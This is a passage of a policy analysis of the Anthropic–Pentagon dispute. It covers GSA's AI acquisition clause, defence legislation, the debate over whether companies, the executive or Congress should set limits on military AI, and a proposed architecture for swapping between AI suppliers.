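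Under both drafts, a limit trained into the model survives better than one the developer has only written down. The June draft also gives the agency's own staff a role they lacked in the March draft. Somebody has to describe the work before the agency may do it, so a purchasing official or lawyer who reads "track claimants by phone location" in a draft order has a chance to object. That protection weakens if agencies write very broad orders.

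### The clause in force since October

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. PSC, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said the obligations on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unworkable (PSC, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the clause anyway at the end of September, with further changes. It took effect on 19 October, though officials could put it into new contracts immediately and add it to existing ones at their discretion. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the changes since June and mentions no return of the lawful-purpose licence or the rule against refusals, so the June approach to permitted uses probably stands. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause still overrides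 conflicting supplier terms, including those users accept by clicking a button.

The wording is final for now, but the clause is not yet a formal regulation. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a standing departure from the agency's published purchasing rules. The clause appears in a memorandum that the agency's senior procurement executive first signed in January and that GSA has since updated. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains the procedure. The clause applies until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. GSA has not given dates for that.

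The clause drops most of the duty to ensure "unbiased" AI. It instead requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend its use at any time. Under the June version, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem.

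Reactions to these powers were mixed. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Tillipman welcomes the removal of a requirement she considers unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF worries that nobody knows what "ideological content" means, and that officials might use the phrase to reject a supplier whose views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a supplier, though much less than earlier drafts did.

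An agency that objects to a supplier's refusals can therefore stop using the product, or threaten to. This power is much milder than the one GSA proposed in March, because the supplier can keep its limit if it is willing to lose the sale. Judge Lin said the Pentagon could lawfully do something similar with Claude.

The clause requires suppliers to tell the agency within seven days about a material change that reduces a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", which suggests that the government may want to keep those safeguards. A civilian agency that handles tax records or medical claims has good reason to worry if a model suddenly becomes more likely to reveal them. Hegseth, by contrast, wants models without constraints on lawful military use.

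Anthropic has kept selling to civilian agencies. On 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives agencies 40 per cent off the price of using Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Under the March draft, such a sale would have required Anthropic to accept the same term it had refused from the Pentagon, unless each agency agreed to an exception.

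### The defence act for fiscal 2027

The annual defence authorisation act is the most likely vehicle for limits on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) approved its version of the fiscal 2027 act on 16 June, and the House passed its version on 22 July. Negotiators released a combined text on 8 December.

The Senate committee's version went furthest on autonomous weapons. It would have written into law the main standard of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the directive's review by senior officials. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not then have waived the review, and the Pentagon could not have dropped the standard by rewriting its own policy. But the law would still have allowed weapons that choose their own targets, which Anthropic's limit forbade.

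The committee also favoured more autonomy. According to its summary, the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The committee sided with the military in a separate dispute over suppliers' control. Its bill would make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data and let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. These provisions concern repairs, not what the military may use a product for, but they suggest that senators who want rules for AI weapons may still dislike a supplier's veto.

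The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee's proposals for a framework to deploy AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The framework fits Hegseth's wish to have new models within 30 days of release, and the reporting programme could give the Pentagon better evidence of how often models fail. The subcommittee also wanted the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, an update Trump separately ordered in June.

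Advocates of stricter rules were still pressing for more in October, months after the House and the Senate committee had finished their versions of the act. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add "robust guardrails" covering safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

The negotiated text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), sets requirements for the autonomy of unmanned surface vessels (section 226), addresses standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones (section 113), and creates a pilot programme on data security for AI systems (section 234). Provisions like these affect what the Pentagon buys and how well it works, but they don't settle whether a model may profile Americans or choose whom to kill.

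It is unclear whether negotiators kept the Senate committee's language on human judgment or any limits on domestic surveillance or supply chain designations. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that they left out any limits on the war with Iran, which suggests they were reluctant to restrict ongoing operations.

### Writing the two limits into law

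Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a separate bill, the AI Guardrails Act. Bills of this type would write limits like Anthropic's into law, so they would no longer depend on a supplier's consent. Legislators drafting them have to answer the questions that Anthropic and the Pentagon could not resolve, in words a court can apply.

A ban on weapons that attack without human involvement has to account for missile defence. If Congress required a person to approve every shot, it would outlaw systems that ships already use against incoming missiles. Congress could copy the directive's exemption for supervised defensive systems, but would still have to decide whether that exemption covers something as large as Golden Dome, the planned missile shield.

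A ban on mass surveillance has to cover purchased data, or it will miss the practice that worried Amodei most. It also has to define "mass". A numerical threshold, such as 1,000 people, would be clear but easy to evade by running several smaller searches. A test based on suspicion would probably work better, such as forbidding an agency to profile Americans it has no specific reason to investigate. Congress would also have to choose which agencies to cover, since a law that applied only to the Pentagon would leave the FBI free to conduct the same surveillance.

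Congress could also narrow section 4713, the power the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit read the section's words "otherwise manipulate" broadly. If Congress limited them to covert or hostile acts, an agency could no longer use the section to exclude a supplier merely for stating its limits openly in a contract, though it could still decline to buy the product.

### What each route can settle

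GSA's clause can determine how a supplier's terms rank against the government's, who may see the data, and whether a use must fall within the order. It cannot forbid a use throughout the government, because an agency can always place a broader order or buy the software some other way. It also doesn't replace the terms the Pentagon negotiates directly with developers.

The executive branch can also change the clause easily. GSA published three substantially different versions in about seven months, and a future official could restore the March language by updating a memorandum. Suppliers would protest again, but a class deviation doesn't require GSA to consider their objections.

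That flexibility lets GSA correct its rules quickly. In June, it exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. By October, it had reversed itself and expressly covered AI tools for documents and office work. If Congress had written the June exemption into a statute, agencies might have waited years for the correction, even as more of their AI use moved into ordinary office software.

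If Congress made it illegal to profile Americans from purchased data, every contract with an "any lawful use" clause would exclude that use as soon as the law took effect. Google and xAI would not have to negotiate it. The ban would also cover the Pentagon's use of any open model it had copied onto its own computers.

Waivers could undo much of this. Suppose a statute banned a use but let the secretary of defence waive the ban in an emergency, with 30 days to inform Congress. A four-day operation would end almost four weeks before the secretary had to tell lawmakers. A waiver that expired after 72 hours unless the secretary notified Congress would be harder to abuse and would still allow for the emergencies the Pentagon fears.

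Secrecy would also make a statute hard to enforce. But inspectors general and congressional committees would have a definite rule to check against, and a Pentagon lawyer would find it harder to approve a use that Congress had explicitly forbidden than one that a company merely opposed.

Congress can sometimes move quickly. The defence act went from the Senate committee's approval to a negotiated text in 25 weeks, while GSA took 32 weeks to get from its first draft to a clause in force. But GSA chose to wait for comments, and an agency can act much faster, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic within days. A separate bill like Slotkin's lacks the defence act's annual deadline. Its supporters' best chance may be to get its provisions into a defence act, where they could still be dropped in private negotiations, like any other provision.

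## Who should set the limits

Congress may yet write limits like Anthropic's into law, and some people who would welcome such a law object to a company imposing the limits itself. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both limits but concludes that they "are not Anthropic's to draw". People arguing about Anthropic often confuse the question of whether a limit is right with the question of who may impose it.

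Others think the limits are too weak. Anthropic's limits allow a model to propose targets as long as people decide. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) praises Anthropic for holding firm but argues that language models should probably not be used in targeting decisions for the foreseeable future. People who work with a system that seems to know more than they do may become less able and less willing to show restraint.

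A person can also support an institution's authority and still oppose a particular use of it. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, gives the example of someone who wants cities to control zoning but opposes their mayor's blocking of all new housing. Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, sees no hypocrisy in opposing how the Pentagon used its power over Anthropic.

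Most of the arguments bear on only one of the two questions.

| Argument | Is the limit right? | Who may impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models make too many mistakes to choose targets | Supports a ban on autonomous weapons for now | No bearing |
| A model can profile a whole population from purchased data | Supports a ban on mass surveillance | No bearing |
| Elected officials answer to voters for wars | No bearing | Favours the executive or Congress over a company |
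| Nobody has to sell a product for a use they reject | No bearing | Lets a company refuse, but not bind other suppliers |
| Another supplier will accept the use | No bearing | No bearing; it concerns whether the limit will work |

### The executive

The Pentagon's supporters argue mainly from accountability. After the California court ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer responded for the America First Policy Institute that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to "profit-seeking corporations". He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a "private veto over lawful operations". The institute's chief legal officer had made a similar argument in April (O’Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).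 The D.C. Circuit later sided with the Pentagon, but its ruling interpreted a statute and did not decide who ought to set limits.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, thinks that defence companies that are choosier about their customers than the law requires are leading the country towards a "corporatocracy" (Angelo 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Wiblin recounts a better argument from Luckey, which is that even a term as innocuous as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires somebody to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that shares in those judgments, Luckey argues, is helping to make military policy.

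*Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Claude to the F-35 fighter. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the jet and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. But the government paid to develop the F-35 for its own needs, whereas Anthropic developed its models mainly for civilian customers and offered them with conditions.

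Grogan prefers a comparison with public utilities. An electricity company can't cut off an arms factory just because it disapproves of weapons, and he thinks a company whose AI has become essential to military operations should have no more discretion than the electricity company does. But utilities have a duty to serve because legislatures and regulators imposed one, often in return for a monopoly. Congress has imposed no such general duty on AI developers, and the Pentagon has agreements with eight other suppliers.

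Emil Michael also invoked Congress's authority, saying in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that no company may dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". But Congress has never decided whether a model may profile Americans from purchased data. The practice may be lawful as a result, but that doesn't mean elected representatives considered and approved it.

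The best reply to all these arguments is that elections are a poor way to control individual uses of a secret system. If a Pentagon agency used a model to list the people at a protest, voters couldn't punish the president for it unless they found out. Even then, they would have only one vote to express their views on this, the wars, the economy and everything else.

Other checks are weak too. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes two kinds of secrecy that compound each other. Classification hides a decision from outsiders, and the AI model's opacity means that even the officials making the decision may not know what led to its recommendation. Courts largely defer to the executive on these matters. Deeks thinks secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, even without bad intent.

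AI also shifts power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers, according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. For example, a lawyer may approve a policy on whom to investigate, but an engineer could double the number of people under investigation by lowering the score at which a model flags someone, without changing the written policy.

Michael answered in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". But someone can trust today's officials and still want limits on their successors. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits for this reason, though a successor could cancel the contract.

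Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should be free to use the tools however it wants. The poll weakens the Pentagon's claim to speak for the public on this issue, but it doesn't give a company a mandate, since nobody elected Anthropic and the public cannot remove its managers if opinion changes.

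### The companies

One argument developers make for setting limits is that they know how their models fail. This is a good reason to take the limit on autonomous weapons seriously, but a much weaker one for the limit on surveillance. Anthropic can explain what Claude could infer from a million people's location records, but that gives it no special insight into how much privacy Americans should give up for security.

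Even on weapons, an AI company's expertise is a better reason to let it issue warnings than to give it a veto. An aircraft maker, for example, tells pilots the maximum safe speed, but a pilot may decide to exceed it to escape a missile.

The other argument is that nobody has to supply a product for a use they reject, whether or not their objection is right. Amodei accepted that it was the Pentagon's "prerogative" to choose contractors that suit it better. Anthropic has also said that no private company should be involved in operational decisions, and on this view its limits only determine what it sells. Wiblin argues that elected leaders in a democracy may make decisions about national security, but private citizens aren't obliged to supply whatever those leaders want on whatever terms they set. A court brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law says that a company may configure its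 products as it sees fit for lawful uses and that the Pentagon may refuse them.

Purchasing law gives the companies some support. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) notes that for more than thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial technology where practicable, and that suppliers normally sell it on commercial terms. But Congress did this to save time and development costs, and little suggests that it meant to give software companies a say in military operations.

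Rozenshtein offers a good test of whether someone believes in a company's right to refuse or just likes Anthropic's limits. In his hypothetical, a new president in 2029 wants to use xAI's models for asylum cases or civil rights enforcement, and xAI refuses. Rozenshtein argues that the president should be able to drop xAI. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's defenders should accept that xAI may refuse and that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude.

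Critics reply that a few companies could shape defence policy without a mandate. Gantt calls this "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the terms on which the government may use a critical technology. How serious this is depends on how many suppliers there are. If only three developers had good enough models and all three refused the same use, their refusal would work much like a law. A single developer's refusal would not have that effect if eight others were willing to sell.

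Gantt also argues that Anthropic displaces democracy more completely than an oil company lobbying for its own profits, because Anthropic claims to act for everyone. This seems wrong, because a lobbyist who succeeds changes the law for the whole country, whereas Anthropic's terms bound only its customers, and the Pentagon went elsewhere.

He is more convincing when he says company limits are fragile, since a new chief executive or board could drop them. Anthropic has already loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it considers a model too dangerous to deploy. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Gantt expected this to add to the pressure to loosen its limits, because shareholders may object to a limit that costs them money.

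Abiri makes a more basic objection, that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". A company can publish its principles and still not answer to the people those principles affect. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a model, and their list overlapped with the company's own by only about half. This suggests that a company's judgment is an unreliable substitute for the public's, although the two lists did not necessarily conflict where they differed, and the experiment was not about war.

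A company's refusal may also achieve little. Rozenshtein predicted in February that if Anthropic kept refusing, the government would get an unrestricted model from someone else. This largely happened, but OpenAI added its restriction on purchased data after a public backlash that Anthropic's refusal had helped create. A supplier that loses the contract can therefore still influence its rival's terms.

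The analyst Ben Thompson, whose argument Wiblin summarises, thinks it was naive to resist at all, because no government will let a private company set conditions on a technology as powerful as Amodei says AI is. Thompson may be right about how governments behave, but Wiblin points out that expecting the powerful to get their way is not a reason to approve of it.

### Congress

Many academic commentators think neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should have been settling these questions. Brianna Rosen of Oxford argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts cannot replace proper rules, and that the gaps in those rules predate the Trump administration and will outlast it. She criticizes OpenAI and the Pentagon for negotiating their safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight.

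A statute is more public than a contract or a usage policy because legislators debate it openly, everyone can read it, and voters can replace the people who wrote it. It would also partly address each side's complaint. The Pentagon's limits would come from elected representatives instead of a supplier, and Anthropic's competitors could not undercut them. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could decide which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what developers must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must disclose about their use.

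Anthropic took a similar position in June, after the government forced it to disable its newest models. It said such limits belong in "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts.

Contracts would still have a role. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends that governments turn their legal and policy aims into contract requirements, which can influence how developers design a system before anyone uses it. This is compatible with Rosen's view if the contract applies a rule that public institutions have already made, because she objects to officials and executives inventing the rule in private.

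The difficulty is that Congress is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that by 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, Congress's contribution seemed to be a letter from four senators asking the two sides to keep talking. Members have since proposed several bills on military AI.

Defenders of Anthropic's limits therefore see them as a sensible stopgap. Gantt disagrees because he thinks an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted the limits, voters would have learned less about its plans and had less reason to demand a law. There is some evidence for this, since the limits were in Anthropic's government terms from 2024 but attracted little public attention until the Pentagon objected to them.

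His historical example is less persuasive. In the 1970s the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress amended the act in 2008 after revelations about the National Security Agency. But the earlier spying had gone on for years before the public found out, and the 2008 amendments also gave the agencies their section 702 powers, so exposure can lead Congress to authorise a practice as well as forbid it. Until Congress acts, even a fragile limit would leave people under surveillance better off than no limit.

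Congress would also struggle to oversee classified uses. Deeks points out that its committees have few staff and limited expertise. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, she described oversight by Congress and the courts as imperfect and reactive. She proposes a framework statute for high-risk AI, modelled on the covert action law. That law requires the president to approve each operation in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees. Under a similar law for AI, the defence secretary might have to approve any new use of a model to rank targets, then inform the committees within 48 hours. Congress would not have to foresee every use, but a committee would still need people who could tell a sound explanation from a bad one.

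Deeks also wants help from outside the usual institutions, including allies and technology companies, because they have expertise and the government needs their cooperation. Developers would have a more modest role than writing the rules, which would come from Congress. A developer that learned of a violation could still object or refuse further work.

Some of the people most affected have no representation in Congress. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, and a law protecting only Americans would not change that. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, argues that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon may decide for itself what AI targeting is lawful. International law sets the most relevant limits for civilians in a foreign war.

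### Making suppliers replaceable

A fourth answer is to let the military switch models easily, so that one company's refusal would matter little. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, by Peng Wei and Wesley Shu, proposes an architecture for this. It defines "decision sovereignty" as the state's control over which model outputs may inform which actions, which model gets a task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval.

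Their design has six layers. A drone's report of vehicles near a bridge might pass through them as follows:

1. Software records where the report came from and how reliable it is.
2. One or more commercial models summarise the report or suggest options.
3. State-controlled software chooses the model for each task, converts its answer into a standard format, and turns to a fallback if the model is unavailable.
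4. The state's own rules determine whether the answer is acceptable and whether a person must review it.
5. An authorised person decides whether to act.
6. A log records the model, the version, the prompt, the rules that applied and what people decided, so that officials can investigate or return to an earlier version.

Suppliers provide only the models in the second layer. The standard format lets engineers change models without rewriting the software that uses the answers. Wei and Shu also want the military to plan for "degraded modes", in which no suitable model is available. Analysts might then use an older model that only sorts reports, or read the most urgent reports themselves.

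Suppose each of three interchangeable models has a 20 per cent chance of refusing a certain kind of task. If the refusals are independent, all three will refuse only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But they probably aren't independent, because developers train their models to avoid many of the same dangers. All three might refuse a request that looks like work on biological weapons.

The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu have not tested it. They also keep some of the underlying methods secret, so outsiders can't check whether those methods would work. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in Maven suggests that switching models is feasible, but it took months. If a contractor such as Palantir built and ran the third and fourth layers, the Pentagon would depend less on AI developers and more on that contractor.

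TechNet's brief also points out that contractors use Claude to write code throughout their products and often can't tell afterwards which lines it wrote, so it is "not a plug-in application" that they can simply uninstall. But this is mainly a problem if a government suspects sabotage and wants all the code Claude wrote removed. If the worry is only that Anthropic might refuse future work, the existing code can stay, because it will keep running without Claude.

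If the Pentagon could easily replace a supplier's model, the supplier would have much less leverage, but the conflict would remain. If a contract forbids a use, sending that task to the supplier's model is still a breach, whoever owns the software that sends it. The Pentagon would have to use another model, and the same dispute would recur if every good alternative had the same limit. The architecture would still make refusals easier to tolerate, because the Pentagon could keep Claude for intelligence summaries and use other models for work that Anthropic rejects. It would then have less reason to punish the company.

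Replacing one model with another that does the same work would not help people who might be under surveillance. Whether a model can be replaced has no bearing on whether a limit is right, and it only partly settles who may impose one. Replaceability moves the right to decide what the contract leaves open from the supplier to the state, but someone in the state still has to write the rules in the fourth layer. If Pentagon officials write them, the executive branch sets the limits through software, whereas if Congress does, the same software could enforce a statute.

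Wei and Shu include one firm limit of their own, that a model's output must never directly trigger the use of force. This rule is close to Anthropic's limit on weapons and stricter than the Pentagon's directive, and it could rule out the automated missile defence that Michael wants. But a military that owned the software could delete the rule, and a supplier it could replace in a day would have little power to prevent that.
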